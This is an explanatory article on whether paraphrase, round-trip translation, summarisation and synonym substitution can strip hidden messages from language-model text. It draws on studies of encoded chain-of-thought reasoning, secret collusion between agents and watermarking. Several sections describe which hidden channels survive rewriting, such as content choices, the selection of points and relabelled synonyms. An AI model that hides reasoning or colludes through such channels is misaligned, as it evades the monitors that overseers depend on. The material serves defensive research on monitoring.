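# Rewriting text to remove hidden information: paraphrase, translation, summarisation and synonym substitution

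## Hidden information in ordinary text, and what a rewrite is meant to do

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, so that observers don't suspect a message is there. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, write text a word or a fragment of a word at a time, and at many steps several continuations would do equally well. A model could hide information in its choices among them. If it did, people monitoring its text would miss that information. One proposed defence is to pass the text through a second system, the rewriter, before it reaches whoever uses it next. The rewriter may be a paraphraser, a translator, a summariser or a program that swaps words for synonyms. It is meant to preserve what the text says while removing anything hidden in the phrasing.

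If someone asks when the library closes, a model can write "It closes at six" or "The library shuts at 6 pm". Most readers learn the same thing from either, but a reader who has agreed with the writer beforehand on what each version stands for also learns a yes or a no, which is one bit of information. Four equally natural phrasings can carry two bits, and in general *n* interchangeable phrasings carry at most log₂ *n* bits. One sentence can hide very little, but a long answer contains many such choices, and the bits add up.

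The surface form of a text is everything that could change without changing what the text says, such as wording, word order, layout and punctuation. A hidden channel is any feature of a text that a writer can vary to carry information a normal reader does not notice. Formatting channels use the layout, for instance spacing or bold type. Wording channels use the choice among equivalent phrasings. Content channels use what the text says. If a user asks for three restaurants, for example, the choice of restaurants may carry a message. Anderson and Petitcolas (1998) give a literary example in *On The Limits of Steganography*, where an author could tie a message so closely to the places in a short story that removing it would mean reworking the plot.

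The distinction matters because most proposals for rewriting aim at a lossless rewrite, one that keeps all the explicit content of the original. Formatting and wording are fair game for such a rewriter. Content, on the face of it, is exactly what it has to leave alone. (A summary is not lossless, since it drops content on purpose. Round-trip translation, which takes a text into another language and back again, at least tries to be.)

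### Capacity

The capacity of a text is the number of bits of hidden information that it can carry reliably to a receiver. With a rewriter in the way, the quantity of interest is how much the receiver can still learn afterwards, which Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, write as

I(M; M̂) = H(M) − H(M | M̂)

Here M is the hidden message, M̂ is the receiver's best reconstruction of it from the rewritten text, and H measures uncertainty in bits. The formula is the initial uncertainty about the message minus the uncertainty that remains after the reconstruction.

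In the library example, a rewriter leaves zero bits if it turns both versions into one standard sentence, or if it picks a version by coin toss regardless of which came in. A rewriter that keeps the original phrasing nine times in ten and switches to the other version one time in ten leaves about 0.53 of a bit, and a writer can still get the signal across by repeating it over several sentences. A rewriter that always swaps each version for the other removes nothing, because the receiver only has to read yes as no. A rewriter removes all the hidden information only if its output no longer depends on which version went in, so the share of words it changes is a poor guide to how much it removes.

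Anderson and Petitcolas connect this to data compression. A program that compresses a document without loss has to store which of several synonymous phrasings the author used, whereas a program that preserves only the meaning can store one phrasing to represent them all. The difference in size between the two compressed files is an upper limit on how much information the choice of phrasing can hide. They add that this limit doesn't establish how much a writer could hide without a capable opponent noticing.

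### Wardens, censors and translators

People reworded suspicious messages long before computers wrote text. Anderson and Petitcolas retell the story of a twentieth-century censor who changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased". The recipient, who had evidently been waiting for a particular word, replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The rewording destroyed the hidden signal but kept the telegram's ordinary meaning, which is what a rewrite is meant to do.

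The academic version is the prisoners' problem, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983 and published in 1984. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but they can write to each other only through a warden who reads everything. The problem came from a real worry about arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities, and each host had to be sure that the sensors reported only what the treaty allowed. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, describes the simplest way to cheat, which uses two encrypted texts that decrypt to the same permitted message. The host decrypts whichever one arrives, finds the expected message and is satisfied. The intended receiver also notes which of the two arrived and so gains one bit of hidden information, as in the library example.

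Later writers distinguished passive wardens, who only read messages, from active wardens, who also alter them. A rewriter is an active warden. According to Anderson and Petitcolas, an active warden can close the hidden channel completely if the warden knows as much as the prisoners about which versions of a message are interchangeable, and if the innocent message can be separated cleanly from the choice of how to express it. The warden can then make that choice at random. If the two can't be separated cleanly, the warden can only reduce how much hidden information gets through. Much of the present disagreement about rewriting is about how cleanly they can be separated in a language model's text.

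Translation entered the field as a way to hide information. *Translation-based Steganography* (Grothoff, Grothoff and colleagues, 2005) describes how a sender can hide a message by choosing among candidate machine translations. Any sentence of some length has many acceptable translations, and the software of the time made so many mistakes that one more odd choice would raise no suspicion. A follow-up, *Lost in Just the Translation* (Stutsman, Grothoff and colleagues, 2006), removed the receiver's need for the original text. Since a translator can overwrite somebody else's hidden message or insert a new one, translation or paraphrase is a defence only if the party with something to hide doesn't control the rewriter. Roger and Greenblatt ask for a rewriter too weak to read the hidden message and pass it on.

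### Three places to put a rewriter

A model that faces a hard question usually writes out its working before it answers. This text is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and developers read it for early signs of bad behaviour. Encoded reasoning is the case where a model stores intermediate steps in the trace in a form readers cannot follow, and later uses them. Training could encourage it by accident: developers reward correct answers and may also penalise some of the steps that lead there. Roger and Greenblatt built a small demonstration. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, to carry one intermediate result in its choice among interchangeable opening sentences, and it then reached the trained answer more often than a copy that had to answer directly. A control copy that opened with a random sentence gained nothing, so the choice itself did the work. (In two of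 six training runs the model never learned to use the code properly.)

To counter encoded reasoning, the rewriter intervenes while the model is still reasoning. The model writes a passage, the rewriter restates it, and the model continues from the restated version. This happens repeatedly, so a hidden step has to survive each rewrite. Roger and Greenblatt estimate that, under good conditions, no more than about 3 bits of hidden information per kilobyte of text get through.

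The second use is one model signalling to another. Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, define secret collusion as agents coordinating against their designer's rules through channels that look innocent. In their account, this might happen when two agents do better at their task by colluding but lose out if caught. Secret collusion then beats both honest work and open collusion. Training toward a badly specified goal could be enough to produce it, without any intention to deceive. But the two agents must first acquire a shared convention. This is less of a problem for a model that stores its own steps, because the same network does the writing and the reading.

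In this setting, the rewriter restates every message between the agents, which can make them worse at their task. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports a trial in ChatDev, a system in which several model agents build software together. Without paraphrasing, 15 of 40 attempts to build four small games succeeded fully. With a paraphraser on every message, 4 did, and with one that took context into account, 3 did. Some hidden channels survived both paraphrasers. The counts are small, and a better paraphraser might do less damage, but agents evidently also rely on details of each other's wording for honest reasons.

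A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer places in a model's word choices so that its text can be recognised later. The methods that Roger and Greenblatt describe slightly raise the probability of some words and lower that of others, and a detector uses the pattern to add up the small deviations over a whole passage. The roles are reversed here, because the developer hopes the signal survives and the rewriting happens after publication, often by someone who does not want the text recognised. Anderson and Petitcolas note that a warden defeats a secret message by detecting it, whereas everyone may know that a copyright mark exists, so defeating the mark means making it useless. Watermarks are relevant to the other two cases because researchers know exactly what signal they put in and can measure how much of it survives a rewrite.

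### Rewriting as a regulariser

In machine learning, a regulariser is a constraint that steers a model away from solutions its developers don't want it to depend on. Rewriting text can act as a regulariser because it makes relying on the text's surface form useless. Developers can impose this constraint at two times.

One time to rewrite text is when somebody uses it, after training has fixed the model's habits. The rewrite destroys any information that depended on the exact phrasing. If the model had been storing information in its word choice for its own later use, it presumably does worse without it.

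The rewriter can also be used during training, where it restates each piece of reasoning the model writes before the model goes on to its answer. If the model hides a number in its phrasing, the number is gone by the time the model would use it, so hiding it earns no reward. The aim is to prevent a habit of hiding information this way from forming. But rewriting changes only the wording, so a code carried by the meaning of the reasoning would still earn reward.

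### How well models can hide information

Language models find it easier to pass a hidden message than to hide their reasoning in text. In 2025 Zolkowski and colleagues tested frontier models, the most capable of the day, and found early and limited ability to do either. According to *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026), the models could pass hidden messages, but their best result in hidden reasoning was tracking a two-valued variable through a few updates. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) also describes early signs of steganography, and proposes measuring it by how much more a text helps a reader who knows the code than an equally able reader who doesn't.

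Models vary a lot in their ability to recover hidden messages, even from identical texts. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, gave three smaller commercial models the same 158 texts containing hidden messages. One model recovered 157 of the messages, another 19 and the third only one. In their main set of 7,200 texts, they found 168 where the receiving model failed although a checking program could reconstruct the message. A receiver's failure to recover a message after a rewrite therefore doesn't show that the message is gone. *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that agents with tools such as code execution and web search can build working hidden channels, so an agent can exceed the limits of a model without tools.

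Hidden reasoning looks harder, though a crude form appears readily. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, trained small models (about 3 and 7 billion parameters) with a penalty for using certain words in their reasoning. The models substituted other words and kept solving the task in the same way. To test whether the reasoning depended on the substitutes, the researchers took a model that was right 98% of the time at tracking a coin through a series of flips, and forced its reasoning to begin with one fixed substitute. Accuracy fell to about 55%, close to guessing. Forcing the same opening without the substitute did not reduce accuracy. In another task, which involved characters in stories, the substitution extended to names that the training had never penalised.

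That is good evidence that penalising words in a trace can remove the words and leave the reasoning, but weaker evidence of concealment. The monitor only searched for forbidden strings, just one of three coin-task runs developed the behaviour, and Schulz and colleagues object that the resulting reasoning stays legible. Paraphrasing might not disturb that reasoning, because a paraphraser may well treat an unfamiliar label as part of the content and copy it.

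Schulz and colleagues separated three skills more carefully: passing a given message, reasoning in an openly illegible format, and reasoning inside text that looks like an ordinary answer to something else. Models learned the first two from examples in the prompt, from reinforcement learning (training by reward) and from direct training on worked examples. They mostly failed to learn the third. After 760 steps of reinforcement learning, a 35-billion-parameter model got only 69% of its hidden reasoning steps right, where guessing gives 50%, while message-passing was nearly perfect within about 100 training steps. Direct training on the third skill worked in six of eleven pairings of model and task, but took 2.4 to 20 times as much training as message-passing. Schulz and colleagues guess that a model struggles to read its last hidden value, update it, hide the new one and write sensible cover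 text all at once. They also reran the 2025 experiments and concluded that the small gain Zolkowski and colleagues had reported was probably not hidden reasoning.

The exception was a puzzle in which the model tries out several packings of weighted items, and any attempt is as good as another. With this cover task, models learned to hide their reasoning by all three methods. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026, did so from the prompt alone and got 92% of the hidden problems right, against 46% with no room to reason. The other eight models in that test did not. The researchers could only prompt the frontier models, and ran their stronger training methods mostly on smaller ones, so the failures on other cover tasks may understate what a large model could learn. They didn't test a rewriter. But the formats that the models mostly failed to learn hid information in layout and other surface detail,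 whereas the puzzle hid it in which packings the model tried, a content channel that a lossless rewrite would keep.

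## How each kind of rewriting removes information

Suppose a text contains the word "big" where "large" would have done equally well. A rewriter can relabel the choice by always replacing "big" with "large" and "large" with "big", randomise it by tossing a coin to pick the word, or standardise it by always writing "large". Comparing one original with one rewrite may show the same edit in all three cases, but the three methods leave very different amounts of hidden information behind. Most rewriters mix the three, and may use a different mixture for word choice than for layout or order.

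### Relabelling, standardising and randomising

Relabelling, which removes nothing, is easy to do by accident. A program that replaces each word with its first synonym in a thesaurus will swap "big" and "large" if each is listed first for the other. Language models can also do this. Anwar and colleagues ran an aggressive paraphraser over texts that encoded a yes or a no in their vocabulary. A receiver that had always read the originals correctly was right about only 38% of the rewrites, where guessing would give 50%. Reversing every reading would have made it right 62% of the time, so part of the signal had survived with its labels swapped.

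Standardising text removes all the information hidden in the features it standardises and none hidden elsewhere. Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, hid short messages in model-written answers in several ways and measured which got past different defences. Stripping out invisible characters destroyed all 104 messages hidden in those characters but none of the messages hidden in word choices. They compare this to an older practice in computer networks, where filters normalise the details of data packets so that fewer of those details can carry covert signals.

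The effect of randomising depends on how often the rewriter does it. Take a text with 100 places where either of two words would do, so that the original can carry 100 bits. The rewriter redraws each word with probability *r* and otherwise copies it. A redraw lands on the original word half the time, so the word changes with probability *r*/2. The capacity left in each choice is

C = 1 − H(r/2), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

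H(*p*) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability *p*. Its maximum is one bit, when *p* is one half. That happens at *r* = 1, when the rewriter redraws every word and no capacity remains.

| Chance of redrawing each word (*r*) | Bits left if the receiver can't tell which words are new | Bits left if the receiver can tell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 71 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 10 |
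| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Redrawing half the words removes about four fifths of the capacity, because the receiver doesn't know which words were redrawn. If it does know, it can skip those words and read the rest, and the loss is then proportional to *r*. This could happen if a rewriter recast some sentences in a recognisable style and copied the others. The capacity left in each case is an upper limit, and to get near it a writer has to spread the message over many choices so that the receiver can correct the errors.

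Hidden information also survives in any text that is not rewritten. To avoid unnecessary changes, a developer might rewrite only the answers that a detector flags. When Dimgba and Williams rewrote every answer, they prevented full recovery of 103 of the 104 messages hidden in synonyms. When they rewrote only flagged answers, with the detector set to raise few false alarms, they prevented full recovery of just one. A more sensitive setting raised this to 72, but it also flagged 35 of 104 answers that contained no hidden message.

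### The data-processing inequality

With M again standing for the hidden message, write X for the original text and Y for the rewritten text. If the rewriter works from the text alone, the three form a chain, M → X → Y, in which the message can affect the rewritten text only by way of the original. The data-processing inequality then states that

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; X)

The rewritten text can't hold more information about the hidden message than the original did. In *Strong Data-Processing Inequalities for Channels and Bayesian Networks*, Polyanskiy and Wu describe this limit as the usual tool for proving impossibility results in information theory. The limit applies to any rewriter, whether its rules are fixed or random. The two amounts are equal when the rewrite keeps everything the original revealed about the message, as relabelling does.

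In practice, the condition that the rewriter works from the text alone can fail. Some paraphrasers also read the user's question to drop whatever doesn't help answer it. In Roger and Greenblatt's demonstration, the hidden step was an election year that the model had worked out from a description of the user. A paraphraser that saw the same description could in principle work out the year too, and its phrasing might then depend on it. The inequality still applies to whatever part of the message can't be inferred from the question. If Q is the question, the inequality becomes I(M; Y | Q) ≤ I(M; X | Q).

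The inequality also counts information that the reader can't use. Anwar and colleagues point out that a French text may be full of information and still be useless to someone who reads only English. Similarly, a rewriter that deciphered a hidden message and wrote it out plainly would add no information about the message, but would greatly help a receiver that couldn't decipher it alone. The inequality therefore doesn't protect against a rewriter that can read the code, which is one reason to prefer a weak rewriter.

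### Synonym substitution

A synonym program goes through a text word by word and replaces some or all of the words that have acceptable alternatives. This overwrites individual word choices but keeps the grammar, punctuation, sentence order, names and numbers, as well as any word for which the program has no alternative. The length hardly changes.

A synonym-substitution program would remove the most hidden information by sorting words into groups of equivalents and always writing the same member of each group. But whether two words are equivalent depends on context. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, gives examples. "Financial institution" can replace "bank" if someone deposits money there, but not if someone ties up a boat there. "Club" and "nightclub" match unless the club is for sports. "Dog" can usually replace "chihuahua"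 in "My chihuahua is sick", but not in a sentence about disliking chihuahuas, because the person may like other dogs. If the program leaves such words unchanged, each can still carry hidden information. Replacing more of them removes more of that information but also introduces more errors in meaning.

How much hidden information a synonym program removes also depends on how the writer hid it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 148 methods of hiding messages in text. Older methods change the layout, words or sentences of an existing text, and they can't hide much because a finished text allows a limited number of harmless changes. Newer methods use the message to guide a language model's choices as it writes new text. Those choices include function words, word order and how a sentence opens, and a thesaurus covers few of them.

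In experiments by Dimgba and Williams, 52 of 160 model-written answers had no suitable place for a coded synonym, and the others carried one to four bits each. Their rules for swapping words were strict, so ordinary prose probably offers more room. Hiding the message in the choice of every token (a word or fragment of a word) instead stored one bit per token, or roughly 60 to 270 bits per answer. A program that swapped a handful of synonyms would leave most of those tokens unchanged.

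### Sentence reordering

Ten sentences can be arranged in 10! = 3,628,800 orders. If every order reads equally well, the order can carry log₂(10!) = 21.8 bits. Shuffling the sentences randomly or sorting them alphabetically removes all of these bits. Reversing the order removes none, because the reversal can be undone. None of these operations changes the words, so the text still carries any information the writer hid in the choice of words.

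Few texts can be reordered so freely. In a proof or a recipe, most sentences depend on earlier ones, and if only one order makes sense, the order can't hide anything. Texts are harder to handle when some orders are equivalent and others aren't. A cautious rewriter might swap only neighbouring sentences. If it divides ten freely ordered sentences into five neighbouring pairs and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap each pair, it removes 5 bits of the information in their order and leaves 16.8.

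To do better, the rewriter has to identify which sentences depend on which. Roger and Greenblatt describe this difficulty for computer code, where two successive function calls may be interchangeable, but only someone who understands the whole program well can be sure. A weak rewriter may therefore have to keep the order of the calls even if it detects a possible signal there. In prose, order also conveys emphasis. People tend to take the first reason in a list as the most important, so shuffling the reasons may change what the text says.

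### Paraphrase

In the definition Wahle adopts, a paraphrase has the same meaning as the original but may use different words and structures. It can change vocabulary, grammar, active or passive voice and the division into sentences, so it can alter far more writing choices than synonym substitution can. It normally keeps the facts, names and numbers, the order of the argument, the space given to each point and the overall length.

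When a language model paraphrases a text, the probability of each word it writes depends on the original wording. In the library example, the paraphraser might open with "It closes at" 60% of the time if the original did so, and 50% of the time if the original began "The library shuts at". This difference preserves about 0.007 of a bit, roughly what would remain if a two-way choice were redrawn at random nine times in ten. A receiver would need well over a hundred such choices to learn one bit, but a long text can supply them, as it does for watermark detectors.

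Paraphrasing removes some features of a text and preserves others. Anwar and colleagues tested two paraphrasers. The milder one kept between 46% and 74% of the original's pairs of neighbouring words, along with its heading style, most of its list formatting and its approximate length, but completely removed a signal carried by the choice between active and passive sentences. The more aggressive one changed much more of the wording and layout, but made some figures and durations less precise. Roger and Greenblatt describe the rewriter's task as standardising the text as well as paraphrasing it. This instruction helps only with the features that the rewriter actually standardises.

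Dimgba and Williams tested full-sentence rewriting against both of their wording channels by asking a small model to change the words and syntax but keep the meaning and useful detail. The rewriting stopped 103 of the 104 messages hidden in synonyms and all 104 hidden by steering the choice of tokens. To read a message hidden in token choices, the receiver has to recompute the writing model's probabilities from the preceding text, so one changed word can garble everything after it. Destroying such a fragile code is easier than removing all the information a sturdier one could use. The receiver also kept its original decoding rules, so a message would count as destroyed even if the rewriting had only changed how it was encoded.

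A paraphraser can't safely replace some of a writer's choices. Roger and Greenblatt mention the example that a writer picks to illustrate an abstract idea, and the large prime number that a cryptographic program needs. A weak paraphraser may detect that either one could carry a message but be unable to produce a good substitute, so it copies the original. They suggest penalising the writer for such choices instead, which in effect standardises them before the text reaches the paraphraser. For instance, a writer might be penalised for not using the standard example of a phenomenon, or for using a prime that doesn't come from a common cryptographic library.

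Phrasings that seem equivalent may also differ in meaning. Ray (2022), in *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, treats "I'm hungry" and "My stomach is grumbling" as two ways of expressing roughly the same content. A commenter objected that people read mood and character into such differences. If so, a paraphraser that gives both sentences the same wording removes a hidden channel but also loses a little of the ordinary meaning.

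### Round-trip translation

In round-trip translation, the second language determines much of what is lost. "Big" and "large" both usually become "grande" in Spanish. The translator then has only "grande" to work from, so it uses its preferred English word, whichever one the original had. Distinctions that Spanish also makes are more likely to survive. For example, a passive sentence can stay passive in both directions. Names, dates and prices also survive, generally in the same sentences and the same order. A language with a very different grammar would probably change sentence structure more than a close relative of English would.

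Translating a text into another language and back may change it less than paraphrasing it once. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models translate paragraphs back and forth repeatedly. They measured the edit distance between each text and the version one round trip later, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (entirely different). The average was 0.13, compared with the 0.68 they report for a single direct paraphrase. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the translation average leaves out the first return to the original language, when the wording has had no chance to settle. Still, a fluent translator that stays close to its source evidently restores much of the original phrasing.

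A sender who controls the translator can hide a message in a round-trip translation, just as in a one-way translation. *Semantic-Preserving Linguistic Steganography by Pivot Translation and Semantic-Aware Bins Coding* (2022) reports that a modified round trip can insert a sizeable message while keeping the text's meaning.

### Summarisation

A summariser leaves out some of a text and restates the rest in fewer words, replacing most of the original phrasing. Because the summary is shorter, fewer of the choices made in the original have a counterpart in it. The summary keeps the points the summariser selected, often in their original order and with their original emphasis, along with any names and figures that belong to them.

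The choice of which points to include can carry information. If a writer makes three of ten equally relevant points, there are 120 possible selections, so the choice can carry log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits. A summary that mentions all three points preserves this information, even if none of the original wording remains. If the summary also keeps the points in order, there are 720 possibilities and the capacity rises to about 9.5 bits.

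A summary with room for only one point passes on less information, and how much less depends on how the summariser chooses that point. If it reliably picks whatever the writer stressed most, the writer can still choose which of the ten points gets through, which conveys log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits. If it picks one of the three at random, the capacity drops to log₂(10/3) = 1.7 bits. Ordinary summarisers are meant to follow the writer's emphasis, so summarising well lets more of the signal through.

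One way to avoid this is to make the summariser fill in a fixed form, with fields such as date, amount and decision. The writer then no longer controls which topics appear, although the entries can still vary. The form also leaves out any useful information that its designer didn't foresee. Roger and Greenblatt's context-aware paraphraser is a milder version of this idea that keeps only the information relevant to the user's question. It can drop an irrelevant remark that carries a message, but it isn't designed to drop a relevant point that the writer chose for a hidden purpose.

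### The rewriter's own choices

Two rewriters that choose between a pair of synonyms can look identical from outside and still not be equally safe. The first ignores the original word and picks a synonym by coin toss. The second keeps the original word on heads and swaps it for the other on tails. In both cases, each synonym comes out half the time whatever the original word was, so a receiver who doesn't know the tosses learns nothing. But if the receiver discovers the tosses, for instance because the program always starts its random number generator from the same seed, it could reverse the second rewriter's swaps and read the whole message. Knowing the tosses doesn't help against the first rewriter, because its output never depended on the original word.

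The tosses also have to be separate. If the second rewriter tosses one coin for the whole text and swaps either all 100 words or none, only one bit of information is lost and 99 remain. A paraphraser that changed the general tone of every sentence in the same way might come close to this, because each sentence would look different but the pattern across sentences would stay the same.

Random rewriting does not necessarily remove more hidden information than rewriting by a fixed rule. Dimgba and Williams ran their rewriter once with a rule of always choosing the likeliest next token, and three times with random sampling. Under the fixed rule, 1 of 104 synonym messages survived intact, compared with 10 of 312 under sampling. Both rates are low, and a message of one to four bits can sometimes survive by luck. The difference may be because always choosing the likeliest token tends to give different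 originals the same wording, whereas sampling sometimes picks the original word.

In a further test, Dimgba and Williams let the sender respond over four rounds to whether its messages had got through, and random rewriting again had no lasting advantage. Randomness is usually defended on the grounds that an opponent can learn a fixed rule and plan around it, but this sender could only pick from a fixed list of codes and couldn't study the rewriter's patterns. The test therefore doesn't show how a sender that learns would fare.

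The rewriter should also be independent of the writer. A copy of the writing model tends to choose the same wording, so it may reproduce a telling phrase. In the discussion under Ray's article, one commenter proposed having a separate model rewrite each step of the reasoning, and also having models with separate training respond to one another's thoughts, which would make a shared code harder to establish. Ray thought that rewriting would reduce the channel's capacity and that using different models would be a barrier to training, but that research at that point should first demonstrate and measure the problem.

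### Chaining rewrites

Each successive rewrite of a text can only reduce the hidden information or leave it unchanged, by the data-processing inequality. If every pass makes fresh random choices, redrawing half of the 100 word choices leaves 19 bits after one pass, 4.6 after two and 1.1 after three. In this simple model, a pass that redraws a fraction *r* of the choices keeps at most (1 − *r*)² of the information that reaches it, which is a quarter when *r* is one half. Three such passes have exactly the same effect as one pass with *r* = 0.875, so repetition is mainly useful when no single pass can be that thorough.

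Language models make fewer fresh choices. Wang and colleagues had eight models paraphrase English sentences 15 times in a row, each time from the previous output. The text settled into a cycle of two versions, with each paraphrase resembling the one two rounds earlier. On a scale where 1 means an exact match, that resemblance averaged 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for Llama 3 70B. The cycle persisted when the researchers alternated between four models or four prompts, and when they raised the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. Requiring more varied grammar in the prompt weakened the cycle. After the first round, the changes were mostly synonym swaps.

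The experiment didn't test whether all the phrasings of a sentence end up in the same cycle. If they do, repeated paraphrasing standardises the sentence, which is what a defender would want for removing hidden information. If they don't, the final version still reveals something about the first. Either way, later rounds remove less and less. Once a text alternates exactly between two versions, further rounds remove nothing. The models' cycles weren't exact, but in the later rounds a model could predict each version from the one after it almost as confidently as from the one before it, and a step that is so easy to reverse probably doesn't remove much.

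Chaining different kinds of rewriting is more promising, because each can replace choices that another preserves. Take a text with 100 two-way word choices, ten sentences that can go in any order and three points chosen from a possible ten. If the writer can make all these choices independently, the text can hide 100 + 21.8 + 6.9 = 128.7 bits. Standardising the words leaves 28.7 bits, and shuffling the sentences then leaves 6.9. Repeating either step, or using any other rewrite that preserves the content, cannot remove those 6.9 bits, because the choice of points is part of the content.

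## The case that rewriting leaves too little hidden information to be useful

A rewriter can still be useful if a few hidden bits survive. Roger and Greenblatt made the best-developed optimistic argument in 2023, proposing that a defender should aim to leave too few hidden bits to reason with, rather than none. A model that can hide hundreds of bits in a passage could store a whole calculation there. If only three bits survive the rewrite, they can't encode even one decimal digit.

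The argument is mainly about long reasoning traces that a rewriter restates piece by piece. If only a few hidden bits survive each rewrite, the model must do any complicated thinking where a monitor can read it, or not do it at all. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, makes a wider argument that could use this limit. A developer would first show that a model can't do a dangerous task without writing out its reasoning, and then that a monitor would catch the dangerous reasoning it writes. Schulz lists paraphrasing among several techniques for keeping the reasoning readable, few of which researchers had tested.

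### Design of the 2023 experiment

Models at the time showed little sign of hiding their reasoning, so Roger and Greenblatt built the best programs they could for hiding random messages in model-written answers, and measured how much of each message survived rewriting. If models are no better than these programs at hiding information, the amount that survived is an upper limit on what a model could get past the rewriter.

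In each trial, an encoder (a program that could call a language model) received a question and a random string of bits, and produced an answer that carried the bits. GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased the answer, and a decoder that knew the question and the code tried to recover the string from the paraphrase. GPT-4 also compared the answer with a reference answer, before and after paraphrasing. The quality score at each stage was the share of comparisons won. The score before paraphrasing matters because training rewards good answers, so a code that makes them worse probably wouldn't survive training. The score after paraphrasing shows whether the rewriter is worth using.

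The questions were 256 varied, often open-ended instructions from AlpacaEval and 254 multiple-choice mathematics problems from AQUA-RAT. The mathematics problems give a writer less freedom in how to answer well.

Two of the six hiding methods were watermarks adapted to carry a message. Two others tied the message to the start of the answer, using either the choice of opening sentence or an irrelevant remark. In the last two, a model had to work a 30-bit message into its answer however it could, and a model had to find it.

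Roger and Greenblatt tried two paraphrasers. They told the plain one to change the format and phrasing but keep all the information. They also gave the context-aware one the question, so it should drop irrelevant remarks that the plain one would repeat.

The hiding programs had advantages over a model writing on its own, because people had designed them and they could run long computations and share secret settings in advance. But they couldn't exploit blind spots in a particular rewriter. Roger and Greenblatt reasoned that developers could fix such blind spots by training the rewriter after the writer's training had ended. They left that training for future work and assumed in the experiment that it would succeed.

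### Counting the bits that survive

To turn the decoder's successes into a capacity, Roger and Greenblatt used the formula

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

Here *n* is the message length in bits and *f* is the fraction of messages the decoder recovers perfectly. The formula takes the *n* bits that perfect transmission would carry and subtracts the receiver's remaining uncertainty about whether the recovered message is right and, if it isn't, which of the other 2ⁿ − 1 messages the encoder sent.

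If the decoder recovers a 4-bit message half the time, the first subtraction is 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5 and the second is 0.5 × log₂(15/0.5) = 2.45, which leaves about 1.05 bits. The receiver would get two bits if it knew which recoveries were correct, so not knowing loses almost one bit. This loss never exceeds one bit, so it matters less for long messages. A 30-bit message recovered half the time still carries about 14 bits.

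The formula treats every imperfect recovery as a complete loss, so it can greatly understate how much information gets through. Suppose a decoder always gets exactly three of the four bits right, and the wrong one is equally likely to be any of them. The receiver has narrowed 16 possible messages down to four, so it has learned two bits. The formula gives only 0.09 of a bit, because the decoder never recovers a whole message.

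Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge that their formula underestimates capacity, so they compared it with two others. One treats each bit separately and drastically underestimates the capacity of some methods. The other counts the wrong bits and tends to give a capacity slightly above zero even for pure noise. All three gave similar overall results. However, none of the decoders were trained on rewritten texts, and one that was might have recovered more information.

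### What got through, and what the rewriting cost

Some methods hid several bits per answer without noticeably lowering its quality, but after rewriting the capacity was almost always below 2 bits. The mathematics answers were about 750 bytes long, so this limit corresponds to the "3 bits per kilobyte" that Roger and Greenblatt give as their main result. Only the two methods that left the hiding to the model got more than one bit through, and they also lowered the quality of the answers most.

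For comparison, they estimated the randomness in ordinary answers from Llama 2 7B, a small open model, at 783 bits for an average AlpacaEval answer and 521 bits for a mathematics answer. Both figures work out to more than 600 bits per kilobyte. A writer that could use all of this randomness to hide information would have about 200 times the capacity that remained after rewriting.

On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5-Turbo's paraphrases kept almost all of GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5-Turbo. The context-aware paraphraser sees the question, so it might have solved the problems itself. To check this, Roger and Greenblatt compared its output with several substitutes, including GPT-4's final answer with no reasoning, the same answer with stock reasoning, and new reasoning that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote with GPT-4's answer as a hint. The paraphrases scored higher than all of them. A weaker model can evidently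 pass on reasoning it wouldn't have produced.

That score measured how good the reasoning looked and ignored whether the final answer was correct. In one of Roger and Greenblatt's examples, the original answer gives the probability of drawing a king and then a heart as 1/20, and the paraphrase gives it as 1/208. (The correct figure is 1/52.) The paraphraser had redone the last multiplication, which may be an improvement in a tutor, but a rewriter is supposed to preserve the text's meaning.

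On AlpacaEval, paraphrasing lowered the quality score by 8%. GPT-3.5-Turbo's own answers lost as much as GPT-4's, so the difference in ability between writer and rewriter can't be the main cause of the loss. Roger and Greenblatt expect a greater loss where the exact wording matters, as in poetry or in editing a text for clarity. They also warn that code and scientific papers may be harder to paraphrase than the text in either of their two datasets.

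At October 2023 prices, paraphrasing all of GPT-4's output with GPT-3.5-Turbo added 5% to the cost. It added about 50% to the waiting time, because GPT-3.5-Turbo was only twice as fast as GPT-4 and had to write a text of similar length. A paraphrasing model ten times as fast as the original model would add about 10%.

The relative price of rewriting can now be lower. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's most capable generally available model for technical work at $40 per million output tokens. *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists a small model at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Rewriting Fable's output with Haiku would therefore add about 1.5% to the cost of that output, or 7.5% if the rewriter's prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. Any reasoning Haiku does before writing would cost extra.

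### Whether models could do better than the hand-built codes

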